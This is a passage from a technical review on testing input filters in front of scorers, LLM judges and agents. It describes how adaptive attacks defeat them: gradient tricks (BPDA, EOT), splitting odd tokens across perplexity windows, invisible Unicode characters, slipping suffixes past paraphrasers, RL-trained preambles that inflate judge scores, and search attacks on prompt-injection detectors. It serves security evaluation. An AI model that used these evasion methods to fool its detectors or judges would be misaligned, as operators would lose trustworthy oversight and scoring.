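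Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, calculated how the share of attacks among inputs affects the precision of a real detector of injected instructions, meaning the share of its flags that are right. When 10% of inputs are attacks, 89.3% of its flags are right. At 1% the figure falls to 43.1%, and at 0.1% to 7.0%. The same detector scored 0.988 out of 1 on F1, which combines precision with the share of attacks caught, on a test set in which roughly half the inputs were attacks.

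Reducing false alarms can help more than catching a few extra attacks, because honest inputs far outnumber attacks. *PromptShield* (2025) makes this argument for detectors of injected instructions. In a hypothetical example in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a defence catches 90% of attacks, and attacks make up 0.1% of interactions. Cutting the defence's false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% raises its precision from 8.3% to 47.4%. The paper recommends giving precision for a range of plausible attack rates, since operators seldom know how common attacks are.

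Some developers report only the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well a detector ranks attacks above honest inputs across all thresholds. Jia and colleagues object that a deployed detector has only one threshold, and a high AUC doesn't guarantee that anyone can find a good one in advance. The share of attacks caught at a low false alarm rate, such as 1%, is more useful. The operator should choose the threshold on one set of inputs and measure the result on another.

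### Which honest inputs to use

A false alarm rate measured on one kind of text may not hold for another. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran fifteen detectors on material that software agents read, such as database records and confirmation messages, after checking that it contained no attacks. One detector, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% and 66.9% of the harmless outputs from two agent benchmarks. PIGuard, the detector that did best on injected exam answers in the previous section, flagged 29.5% of the outputs from the first benchmark, including a message that said only "Password updated."

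Exam answers differ from these inputs too, so the operator of a grading platform can't rely on any of these rates. The honest set should come from the platform's own submissions and include the kinds most likely to trigger false alarms. Shire and Kim collected harmless prompts about security, system instructions and similar subjects from public collections. The detector with an F1 of 0.988 flagged 31.4% of them. It gave most of the flagged prompts scores near the top of its range, and no threshold brought false alarms on this set below 10% while keeping F1 at 0.95 or more.

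Shire and Kim warn against reading such figures as forecasts, because they chose the prompts for their difficulty. A tester can report results for ordinary and difficult honest inputs separately. In a computer security course, though, an essay that quotes an attack is an ordinary input, and a detector like this one could wrongly flag a large share of the class's essays.

### Running costs

A filter also takes time and money to run on every input, including the great majority that contain no attack. Zhang and colleagues measured eleven chatbot defences on safety, task performance, refusals of harmless requests and the number of tokens processed. Tokens are the pieces of text a language model reads and writes, and providers usually charge by the token. A perplexity check added little cost and mostly preserved performance on difficult tasks, but it refused many harmless requests. SmoothLLM,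 which processes several altered copies of a prompt, was among the most expensive.

An evaluation of a filtered scorer should count the delay and computation the filter adds per input, and the staff time spent on rejected inputs. In the example above, the 19 hours of teachers' time may well cost more than the detector's computation.

### What stored attacks leave open

Li, Xu and colleagues say they did not test attacks designed with the defence in mind. Their figures of 16.79% and 27.33% therefore apply to attackers who ignore the filter, and an informed attacker may do much better. Liu likewise calls the detection rates in that study upper bounds, because its attacks came ready-made from public benchmarks.

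*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports tests of software agents against fixed attacks and against attacks that the researchers revised after seeing how the defended system responded. Averaged over several defences on one model, the highest success rate was 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with revised ones. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the revised ones on 40 cases from a subset described as vulnerable, so the choice of cases may explain part of the difference.

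In a closer example, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that conventional attacks on Alibaba's judge failed against the platform's internal defences. Li, Xu and colleagues then added a long, irrelevant ending to text they had improved through repeated trials, and the average subscores rose from about 1.5 to over 6.0. The platform would have passed a test that used only the conventional attacks.

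Benign utility, the false alarm rate and running costs, all measured on honest inputs, don't depend on how clever the attacker is. The tester can therefore reuse the results in the adaptive test as long as the filter, its settings and the honest traffic stay the same. If the developers respond to a new attack by lowering the detector's threshold, they have to repeat these measurements.

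## Attack the filter and the scorer as one system

In an adaptive test, the tester plays the attacker and searches for inputs that get an undeservedly high score from the filter and scorer together. For images, the usual search follows the gradient, which gives the rate at which the score changes as each number in the input changes. A common method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats one step many times:

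$$x_{i+1}=\Pi_S\big(x_i+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x f(P(x_i))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, the sign keeps only the direction of change for each number, and $\Pi_S$ moves the result back to the nearest allowed input. The method is called "descent" because most users minimise something, but here it maximises the score. If the tester leaves out the filter by using $\nabla_x f(x_i)$, the attack is static however many steps it takes. Most of the work therefore goes into getting a useful gradient for $f(P(x))$, and how to get one depends on the filter.

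Most of the experiments below test attacks on image classifiers, which assign each picture to a class. They measure robust accuracy, the share of pictures a classifier still labels correctly under attack. The methods carry over to scorers if the tester aims for a higher score instead of a wrong label, but the percentages don't carry over. Gushchin and colleagues' benchmark tests image-quality metrics, which are scorers.

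### Filters with a usable gradient

Some filters, such as blurring, are smooth functions. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_x f(P(x)) = J_P(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=P(x)},$$

where $J_P$ contains the rates at which the filter's outputs change with its inputs. Ordinary machine-learning software computes this automatically once the tester puts the filter and scorer into one program.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner tested a classifier behind a filter that replaces each pixel with the average of a 3-by-3 block. When they attacked the classifier alone and then blurred the pictures, 80% of the attacks failed. Attacks made this way needed changes three times as large to survive the blur. But an extra layer at the start of the network can do the same averaging, so Carlini and Wagner also attacked the blur and classifier as one network. This attack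 needed no larger changes than an attack on the unfiltered classifier.

A filter that is a neural network gives the attacker a second target. *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (2021) describes attacks on such a filter that left more noise in the filter's output than in the attacked picture. The paper proposes training the filter on attacks against the whole system.

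### Filters without one

Rounding, JPEG compression and many other filters have a gradient that is zero or doesn't exist. Suppose a filter rounds each coordinate to the nearest 0.25, and the scorer is $f(a,b)=2a-b$. The input (0.20, 0.60) becomes (0.25, 0.50) and scores 0. A tiny change to either coordinate leaves the rounded values the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD never changes the input. A tester who ran only this attack would wrongly report that the defence is perfect.

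The way around this is to treat rounding as the identity, a function that changes nothing, but only when computing the gradient. The gradient of $2a-b$ is $(2,-1)$, so the attacker should raise $a$ and lower $b$. The tester moves both coordinates by the same amount and scores the result with the real filter in place:

| Move | Input | After rounding | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
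| None | (0.20, 0.60) | (0.25, 0.50) | 0 | −0.20 |
| 0.10 | (0.30, 0.50) | (0.25, 0.50) | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | (0.40, 0.40) | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.23 | (0.43, 0.37) | (0.50, 0.25) | 0.75 | 0.49 |

Even a tiny move raises the score without the filter, but with the filter the score doesn't change until the move reaches about 0.175, where $a$ starts rounding to 0.50. So the filter forces the attacker to make a larger move, but the scorer still overrates inputs with a large $a$, and such inputs still reach it. A move of 0.23 even raises the score more with the filter (by 0.75) than without it (by 0.69), because rounding moves both coordinates further than the attacker did.

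If the threat model limits changes to 0.1, the filter protects this input but not one that starts at $a=0.37$, where a change of 0.005 is enough for an attack to succeed. The tester therefore needs to try many starting inputs and several sizes of change.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner named this technique backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Its simplest version uses

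$$\nabla_x f(P(x))\approx \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=P(x)}.$$

The tester runs the input through the real filter, computes the scorer's gradient at the filtered input, and applies that gradient to the original input. This works if the filter's output stays close to its input. For other filters, the tester replaces the filter's derivative with that of a smooth function that behaves similarly. Athalye and colleagues found that this substitute must be used only to calculate the gradient, because using it in place of the real filter throughout made the attack much weaker or useless.

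BPDA often needs more steps than an attack that uses exact gradients, because each step is slightly wrong. It may also make no progress for a while. In the rounding example, with steps of 0.05, the first three steps leave the score at 0 and the fourth raises it to 0.5. An attack that stops when the score stalls would miss the weakness.

### From input transformations to obfuscated gradients

For a while, a missing gradient looked like a good defence. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, argued that a filter should ideally be complex, non-differentiable and perhaps random, so that even an attacker who knew it would struggle. They tested five filters on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs:

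- cropping and rescaling
- reducing each colour to 3 bits, which leaves eight possible values and is much like the rounding above
- JPEG compression
- keeping a random half of the pixels and filling in the simplest picture that fits them
- rebuilding the picture from small patches of clean photographs, a technique called quilting

The best filters tested stopped 60% of attacks when the attacker had the classifier's weights and 90% when the attacker didn't. The attacker with the weights didn't know about the filter, so the 60% figure covers only attacks that were not designed to evade it.

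Athalye and colleagues attacked all five filters. They used the identity version of BPDA for colour reduction and JPEG compression, averaged over random draws for cropping, and combined the two methods for the other two. For every picture, their attack made the classifier choose a wrong class picked in advance. With the strongest filter, accuracy fell to 0% at the smallest change that Guo and colleagues had considered.

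These filters came from one of nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined, all accepted at the same 2018 conference. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, which are missing, random or numerically unusable because of the defence's design. Their attacks broke six of these defences completely and one partly.

Combining a filter with adversarial training can leave a model less robust than adversarial training alone, as happened with thermometer encoding. This filter turns each pixel value into a row of yes-or-no answers about whether it is above 0.1, above 0.2 and so on. The combination seemed to keep 80% accuracy under attack, but BPDA with a smooth substitute reduced this to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50%. Athalye and colleagues attribute the result to the weak attack used in training, which left the network unprepared for a stronger one.

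### Filters that make random choices

A random filter may crop a picture differently each time, or add fresh noise. A gradient computed for one draw may be misleading for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) attacks the average score instead. If $\theta$ stands for the filter's random settings and $m$ for the number of draws, then

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[f(P_\theta(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\nabla_x f(P_\theta(x))\big]\approx\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_x f(P_{\theta_j}(x)).$$

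The tester computes a gradient for each of $m$ random draws of the filter's settings, averages the gradients and takes one step. The attacker needs to know how the filter draws its settings, but not which ones it will draw next.

One of the defences in the 2018 study randomly enlarges a picture and then adds a border of random width on each side, producing one of about 12,500 possible results. Its developers attacked it using a small, fixed set of these results, and accuracy stayed at 32.8%. They called a larger attack computationally impossible. EOT reduced accuracy to 0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong all ten times.

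If a filter is both random and non-differentiable, the tester combines EOT with BPDA. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) tested filters of this kind on networks that label every pixel of a picture. Averaging over 10 draws removed most of the protection. Random JPEG compression and blurring still helped slightly, but random colour changes didn't help at all.

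Randomness can even weaken a filter. Suppose the rounding filter adds uniform random noise between −0.125 and 0.125 to each coordinate before rounding. A value of 0.30 now rounds to 0.25 in 80% of cases and to 0.50 in the rest, which averages 0.30. Every other value also averages to itself, so the average filtered score is exactly $2a-b$, the same as with no filter. A move of 0.1, which gained nothing against plain rounding, now raises the average score by 0.3.

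With a random filter, the tester also has to decide what counts as success. *Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that an attacker should average over enough draws to estimate the system's expected output reliably before claiming that an attack worked. This is right if the operator averages several scores, and it also suits reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from the general tendency of many scores. But a vendor who can resubmit and keep the best score needs only one lucky draw. An attack that works on 10% of draws will succeed at least once in ten tries about 65% of the time.

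### How much averaging an attack needs

A random filter does not always call for EOT, though testers often assume it does. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) repeated earlier attacks on five random defences with a single draw per step, changing the step size and the number of steps where necessary. Success rates stayed between 96.1% and 100%. Against the random enlarging and padding, 200 gradient computations worked as well as the original 30,000. Each PGD step uses a new draw, so a long attack with small steps averages over the randomness even without EOT.

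EOT begins to help when the filter is more random. Gao and colleagues tested a filter that adds strong noise, allowing each attack 1,000 gradient computations per picture. Attacks succeeded 40.3% of the time with 100 steps and 10 draws per step, and 34.8% of the time with 1,000 steps and one draw per step. They recommend tuning a standard attack first and adding complications only if it fails. Comparing attacks at an equal number of gradient computations also seems sensible, since EOT with 20 draws needs 20 times as many per step as an attack with one draw.

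Very random filters can defeat ordinary EOT as well. Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) applies a random series of changes to each picture, such as rotation, noise and compression. Its developers reported robust accuracy 24 times as high as that of adversarial training. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt it for Imagenette, a set of ImageNet photographs in ten classes. They attacked it with EOT and several ways of computing the gradient:

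| Gradient used in the attack | All transformations | Only those with exact gradients |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| BPDA with trained substitutes | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity for every transformation | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact gradients where available, trained substitutes elsewhere | 25.2% | – |
| Exact gradients throughout | – | 26.1% |

The figures are accuracy, so a lower number means a stronger attack. BaRT's original evaluation used BPDA with small neural networks trained to imitate the transformations. Those networks worked worse than simply assuming that the filter changes nothing. One reason is that each output pixel could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, so the networks couldn't imitate a crop that moves parts of a 224-pixel picture much further. Their errors may also have built up over several transformations. A published BPDA result may therefore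 be far from the worst case, and a tester using trained substitutes should check how well they match the real filter.

Next, Sitawarin and colleagues tuned a random filter to be as strong as they could make it, using only transformations with exact gradients. Accuracy was 89.0% without an attack and 70.8% under standard EOT. AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks, left accuracy at 85.5%. Each of those attacks usually stops at the first wrong label, which a random filter can produce by chance. The researchers' own attack lowered accuracy to 6.3%.

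The new attack changes the standard EOT attack in three ways. It averages the network's raw outputs before computing the loss, gives more weight to gradients that pass through skip connections (shortcuts that carry data past some of the network's layers), and uses an optimiser that smooths out noisy steps. All three changes mattered. Accuracy fell to 23% with only the new optimiser, and to 51% with the other two changes but no smoothing. The attack needed more than 1,000 steps before it levelled off. On CIFAR-10, a standard test set of smaller images, the attacks differed modestly, with 33.8% accuracy under standard EOT and 29.9% under the new attack. A good result for EOT on one dataset may therefore not hold on another.

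### Random variation against a scorer trained to ignore it

A more basic problem with random filters is that training a classifier to tolerate them can remove their protection. Random changes make the classifier less accurate on pictures no attacker has altered, so developers usually train it on filtered pictures until it gives the same answer whatever the filter does. But if $f(P_\theta(x))=f(x)$ for every input and every random setting, the filtered scorer is identical to the unfiltered one.

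Gao and colleagues work this out for a simple case. Inputs are single numbers from two equally common classes, one centred on +1 and the other on −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier looks only at whether the number is positive. The filter adds random noise averaging +1, which shifts the inputs and spreads them out. Their formulas give the figures below if the noise also has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker can move an input by 0.5:

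| System | Correct without attack | Share of those still correct under attack | Correct under attack, out of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Filter, classifier unchanged | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Filter, classifier adjusted to it | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Adjusted classifier, majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

The filter helps by the measure that Gao and colleagues use, shown in the middle column. The benefit shrinks when the developers adjust the classifier and disappears when they take a majority vote. The last column casts doubt on the benefit even before those changes, because fewer inputs are correct under attack with the filter than without it. The surviving share looks better because the filter also causes many errors on honest inputs. The researchers also attribute the apparent robustness to these errors.

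Their experiments with real pictures show the same pattern. They applied up to six of BaRT's transformations to pictures from Imagenette. Further training on transformed pictures raised accuracy on honest pictures above 90%, but it also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. With added noise, training also made the attacks more successful, though the filter still had some effect.

This conflict is hard to avoid in a filtered scorer. An essay's mark shouldn't depend on which random paraphrase the judge receives, so the operator has good reason to train or choose a judge whose marks don't vary with the paraphrase. A random filter could avoid the conflict if it changed the scores of attacked inputs a lot and those of honest inputs very little. Gao and colleagues suggest looking for such filters. They also accept that random filters can slow down an attacker who has few queries and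 doesn't know the transformations. Tramèr and colleagues add that randomness seldom helps a defence unless it has a principled role in the design.

### Filters that reject inputs

With a rejecting filter, the attacker needs a high score and a suspicion value below the threshold. The tester can put both aims into one objective:

$$\max_{x'\in S}\; f(x')-c\,\max\big(M(x')-\tau,\,0\big).$$

The second term is zero as long as the input would pass, so the search is penalized only for suspicion that would lead to a rejection. The constant $c$ sets the weight of the penalty. If quality scores run from 0 to 100 and suspicion from 0 to 1, then with $c=1$ the penalty can never exceed one point, and the detector will have little effect on the search. If $c$ is far too large, the search may find inputs that avoid suspicion but barely raise the score. The tester should try a wide range of values. If the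 system also rewrites inputs, $f(P(x'))$ replaces $f(x')$, and $M$ has to be applied to whichever version the real detector receives.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, in which Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors, shows how much this objective matters. One detector was a separate neural network trained to recognise attacked pictures. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it caught 98% of attacks when the attacker didn't know about it. Carlini and Wagner then combined the detector and classifier into a single function with an extra class for "attack", scaled so that neither part dominated the other. Their attack on this function succeeded every time, and the average change to a picture rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

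Another detector measured how much a picture resembled the training pictures of its predicted class. Carlini and Wagner first fooled the classifier and then adjusted the result until the detector accepted it. The two phases let them use a different value of $c$ in each. They also aimed for pictures that looked more typical than half of the training set, instead of stopping just under the threshold. The average change rose to 3.81, a level at which people begin to notice it.

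A third detector ran the network 30 times with random parts switched off and rejected pictures whose predictions varied too much. It still caught 60% of the attacks made with the first combined objective. Carlini and Wagner traced the problem to the objective's suspicion value, which varied so widely that no single $c$ suited the whole search. They dropped that value and looked for pictures that many random versions of the network would misread in the same way. Predictions for such pictures vary too little for the detector to reject them, and this attack succeeded 98% of the time.

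A tester who had stopped after the first objective would have reported that the detector caught most informed attacks. The detector did make attacks harder. On CIFAR-10, attackers had to change images about five times as much as without it, although people still couldn't see the changes. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken.

### Diffusion purification

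The hardest image filters to test use diffusion models, which generate pictures by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. The filter cleans a picture by adding noise and then having the model remove it. It must add enough noise to drown out the attacker's changes without destroying the picture's content.

DiffPure, the best-known filter of this kind, runs a neural network dozens of times for each picture. Computing an exact gradient through the whole process can take more memory than is available. DiffPure's developers therefore used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving an equation numerically instead of storing every step. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the developers' original result on CIFAR-10 as 70.64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

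Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, doubted that the adjoint method and BPDA gave good enough gradients. Where memory allowed, they computed the gradient through the complete filter. Otherwise they used a shortened copy that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. The attack always had to fool the real filter. They combined PGD with EOT, using 200 steps and 20 random draws per step in their main experiments. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell sharply for all four filters below:

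| Filter | Earlier method | Robust accuracy with that method | With gradients through the filter or its shortened copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Adjoint | 74.4% | 46.8% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| ADP | BPDA | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DISCO | BPDA | 47.2% | 0% |

DISCO, a neural filter that doesn't use diffusion, kept no accuracy in this test. The choice of attack mattered as well as the gradient. With the shortened copy, AutoAttack left DiffPure at 63.6% accuracy, while PGD with EOT left it at 46.8%. Lee and Kim recommend PGD with EOT, using the gradient of the complete filter if memory allows.

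*ADBM* (2024) later tested DiffPure without the shortened copy. It used gradient checkpointing, which stores some intermediate results and recomputes the rest when needed. This takes longer but gives the full gradient. With DiffPure running 100 denoising steps, the scorer got 90.49% of pictures right without an attack and 45.83% under attack, which is close to Lee and Kim's figure. The agreement makes it less likely that the shortened copy caused their lower figure. *DiffAttack* (2023) saves memory by processing the steps in segments, and also tries to make the cleaning go wrong at intermediate steps. It reports a large improvement over earlier adaptive attacks.

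*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, a 2026 paper, helps explain why simple BPDA failed. Blurring and JPEG compression change a picture little, so the identity is a fair approximation of them. Diffusion filters noticeably change even clean pictures, so the approximate gradient no longer matches what the filter does. The paper also finds that these filters rarely restore the original picture, and that in many places they weaken or redirect the attacker's changes. That may be enough to recover a class label, but an image-quality score could still change if the cleaned picture has lost some detail.

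As of 2026, diffusion purification seems to provide some real protection against small changes, but much less than its developers first reported. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had 0% accuracy under attack in tests by Sitawarin and colleagues, so DiffPure's 46% is a substantial improvement, though a stronger attack may lower it. Researchers are still developing these filters, including *NADD* (2026). An operator considering one should ask for results from a full-gradient attack with EOT, and should expect the test to take a lot of computation because every step of the attack runs the filter many times.

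## Test text filters: perplexity, paraphrase, normalisation and detectors

Gradients are a poor guide for attacks on text because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by tiny amounts. In their tests of chatbot defences, Nasr and colleagues found gradient attacks on language models unreliable, and they recommend editing the text directly. In their search attack, a language model proposes new versions of a text, the tester runs each one through the whole defended system, and the model revises the most promising ones. The search uses only the system's outputs, so lacking a gradient doesn't protect a text filter from it.

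Text filters check for features that known attacks tend to have, such as improbable wording or a command addressed to the judge, rather than whether a text deserves its score. An attack without those features can therefore pass. A tester should write down which features the filter checks for, then look for texts that get undeserved scores without them.

### Perplexity, whole and in windows

A language model gives each token a probability, based on the tokens before it. For a text of $n$ tokens $w_1,\dots,w_n$, the survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) defines perplexity as

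$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \Pr(w_i\mid w_{<i})\Big).$$

If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Suppose a student's answer has 90 tokens and a perplexity of 20, and the student adds ten odd tokens whose own perplexity is 8,000. Perplexity is calculated from the average of the tokens' log probabilities, so the perplexity of all 100 tokens is only about 36, and a filter with a threshold of 50 would let the answer through.

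A windowed filter calculates the perplexity of short stretches of text and uses the highest value. *SCI-Defense* (2026) describes one for LLMs that rank search results, with consecutive windows of ten tokens. If the student's ten unusual tokens fill one window, the highest value is 8,000. If they are split evenly across two windows, it is about 400. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), a windowed filter needed a threshold of 5,000 to let 99.9% of benign prompts through. At that threshold, the filter would catch the tokens in one window but miss them when split across two. A window that moves one token at a time avoids this problem. The tester should also try long texts, because the filter in *SCI-Defense* checks only the first 1,024 tokens.

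Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, which has little to do with the text's merit. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives an example from GPT-2, a small language model, in which "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137, "This film is bad" has 237, and "This film is goodd" has 1,045. The harmless typo raises perplexity far more than reversing the meaning does. Perplexity filters can therefore flag honest inputs. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), an early test of simple chatbot defences, such a filter flagged about one in ten harmless prompts.

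### Paraphrasing, re-tokenisation and normalisation

Paraphrasing removes score gains that depend on exact wording. Gains from a confident tone or a false claim can survive, because a good paraphrase preserves the tone and the claim. The paraphraser is also a language model, so the submission may influence it too.

Re-tokenisation, which might split "unfair" into "un" and "fair", disrupts attacks that depend on a particular sequence of tokens, such as strings built token by token by an automatic search. But a plain request for full marks keeps its meaning however the filter splits the words. The judge may also handle unfamiliar pieces poorly, which could explain the large loss of benign utility in RobustJudge's test.

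Normalisation works on the characters in a text. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes some that take up no space on the screen. In *Fall of Giants*, Pajola and Conti (2021) listed 24 of these and inserted some into the negative words of hateful tweets. A reader sees no difference, but software may no longer recognise the word. This changed the results from eleven of twelve commercial text services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. One invisible character per negative word reduced the median negativity from 0.35 to 0 in VaderSentiment, a free program that scores sentiment. Stripping out the characters restored the original scores.

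A tester can check a normaliser almost completely by running every listed character through it. The normaliser protects only against those characters, so an attack written in ordinary letters passes unchanged. Normalisation can damage honest work. NFKC, a common form, turns "x²" into "x2", which could make a correct maths answer wrong. NFKC also leaves the zero-width space in place, so the operator needs a separate step to remove it. Rejecting every text with an invisible character would block honest essays in Persian, whose spelling uses one.

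### The Purple Problem

When a chatbot defence fails, people can disagree about whether the response was harmful. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) removes this uncertainty by defining a response as unsafe if it contains the word "purple" and safe otherwise.

They fine-tuned three chat models to avoid the word, and all three avoided it on all 285 test questions, such as which colour red and blue make. They then used an automatic search called GCG to find suffixes, strings of tokens that make a model use the word when added to the end of a question. With a suffix and no filter, the models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time.

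The researchers then put three defences in front of the fine-tuned models:

- a paraphraser, for which they used ChatGPT
- an in-context defence, which puts four examples of refused questions before the user's question
- a perplexity filter that also considers the length of the prompt

In the adaptive attacks, the attacker knows the whole system. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model avoided the word, in the order Llama-IT, Vicuna, Llama-2-chat.

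| Defence | Natural questions | Stored suffixes | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 99.6 | 10.2 / 37.5 / 17.9 |
| In-context examples | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 100 / 1.8 | 0 / 6.7 / 0 |
| Perplexity | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 6.7 / 24.2 |

Paraphrasing and perplexity filters look almost perfect against stored suffixes, but simple adaptive attacks defeated both. To beat the paraphraser, the researchers worded the prompt so that the suffix came through intact. To beat the perplexity filter, they added predictable text, which lowered the prompt's average perplexity. Almost all of these prompts had a lower perplexity than any natural question, so no upper limit on perplexity could have separated the two groups.

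The in-context examples had no effect on two of the models but stopped every stored suffix on Vicuna. A tester who used only Vicuna would have ranked the examples with the best filters. When the researchers searched again with the examples in place to find new suffixes, Vicuna avoided the word only 6.7% of the time.

Adding predictable text to a prompt lowers its average perplexity, but a windowed filter can still detect the odd tokens. In *Baseline Defenses*, attacks that also aimed for low perplexity almost always passed the plain filter, while only 20% passed the windowed one. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model* later tested a search that discarded every candidate the windowed filter would reject. The search succeeded against a model with strong safety training, and the paper found no reason to prefer the windowed filter as a defence. The 20% pass rate therefore depended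 at least as much on the earlier attack as on the filter.

Kim and colleagues attribute the failures to the gap between what a filter checks in the input and what the defender wants to prevent in the output. In their test, the defender can close this gap with a few lines of code that block any response containing "purple". An operator of a scorer has no equivalent check, because a program that could reliably recognise an undeserved score would already be a better scorer. The closest substitute is to have people mark a sample of the submissions, since marking all of them would be too slow.

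### Fluent attacks and the preamble study

Attackers who write ordinary sentences may not need to adapt to a perplexity filter. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) ran such a filter on 3,000 attempts to get forbidden answers from chatbots using fluent text. The filter flagged none of them at any of five thresholds, although 346 of the attempts succeeded. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also reports that perplexity worked poorly against readable attacks, though it worked extremely well against an automatic search that produces gibberish.

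Lowering the perplexity threshold may not help. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) measured the perplexity of documents that an attacker had planted in collections searched by an LLM. In a collection of financial texts, the planted documents averaged 11.4 and the legitimate ones 20.1. The AUC was 0.197, meaning that a planted document had higher perplexity than a legitimate one only about 20% of the time. Blocking unusually fluent documents instead would remove good legitimate ones.

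The attack in *Someone Hid It* (2026) raised the perplexity of the documents it altered, but most stayed below the hundredth-highest value in a collection of about 50,000. An operator could therefore delete the 100 documents with the highest perplexity and still miss most of the altered ones. The planted documents in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) were easier to spot at first, but a simple edit that preserved their meaning lowered their perplexity to 14.4, below the average for clean documents.

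The best evidence for LLM judges comes from Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a language model to write preambles, which are instructions placed before a question and given to the model that answers it. The judge, a model called Command R+, saw only the answer. Training rewarded preambles that led to higher marks from the judge. Some of the preambles were barely readable, but the resulting answers were fluent.

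On the MT-Bench questions, the average score for answers from Command R7B, a small model, rose from 7.29 to 7.93 out of 10. Larger models gained less, with increases of 0.35 points for Command R and 0.16 for Llama 3.1 70B. The method also worked on judges not used in training. Scores for the small model's answers rose by 0.49 points with GPT-3.5 as the judge, 0.31 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.42 with Claude Haiku.

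These gains don't seem to reflect better answers. Across all the models, 45.9% of answers to maths and reasoning questions were correct without the preambles and 44.2% with them. People who marked the small model's answers without knowing which were which gave averages of 6.22 and 6.24. Alazraki and colleagues suspect that the judge was rewarding layout, because the preambles led to answers with clearer paragraphs and headings. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

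They compared how easy it was to detect these answers and answers altered by five older attacks, which change an answer after the model has written it. The perplexity filter used a sliding window of ten tokens, and its threshold allowed false alarms on at most 5% of unattacked answers. Sixteen annotators who knew about the possible attacks also looked for signs of them.

| Attack | Flagged by the perplexity filter | Flagged by people |
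|---|---|---|
| None | at most 5% | 12% |
| Adding a phrase found by automatic search | 96% | 97% |
| Adding a polished second version | 34% | 95% |
| Adding an invented citation | 12% | 96% |
| Adding a claim that most people rate the answer highly | 7% | 100% |
| Lengthening the answer | 9% | 49% |
| Preambles | 10% | 14% |

The perplexity filter caught little besides the odd phrase. People easily spotted several fluent additions that it missed, such as the claim about other people's ratings. Neither the filter nor human review worked well on the preamble answers, which people flagged about as often as untouched ones. The filter did this poorly even though the attack was not adapted to it, since nothing in the training rewarded low perplexity. The study covers only these two detection methods. A paraphraser that flattened the layout might remove some of the attack's gain.

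SCI-Defense tries to cover more kinds of attack by combining perplexity with other checks. One uses a language model to judge whether a product description is written to persuade the ranker. Another looks for superlatives or star ratings that contradict the product's recorded rating. Checking a claim against a separate record comes closer to testing whether the product deserves its score than checking the wording does, but it works only where such a record exists.

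### Trained detectors

A trained detector is usually a small language model fine-tuned to tell harmless texts from known attacks, so in effect it tests how closely a text resembles the attacks in its training data. It may miss a new attack that reads like an ordinary note, and the preamble answers contain no injected command for it to find.

Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and travel tasks for software agents, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material the agent reads. After each attempt, their search received the detector's decision and confidence score. It could make up to 800 queries. These are the results for an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro:

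| Detector | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| PromptGuard | 72.2% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 58.8% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
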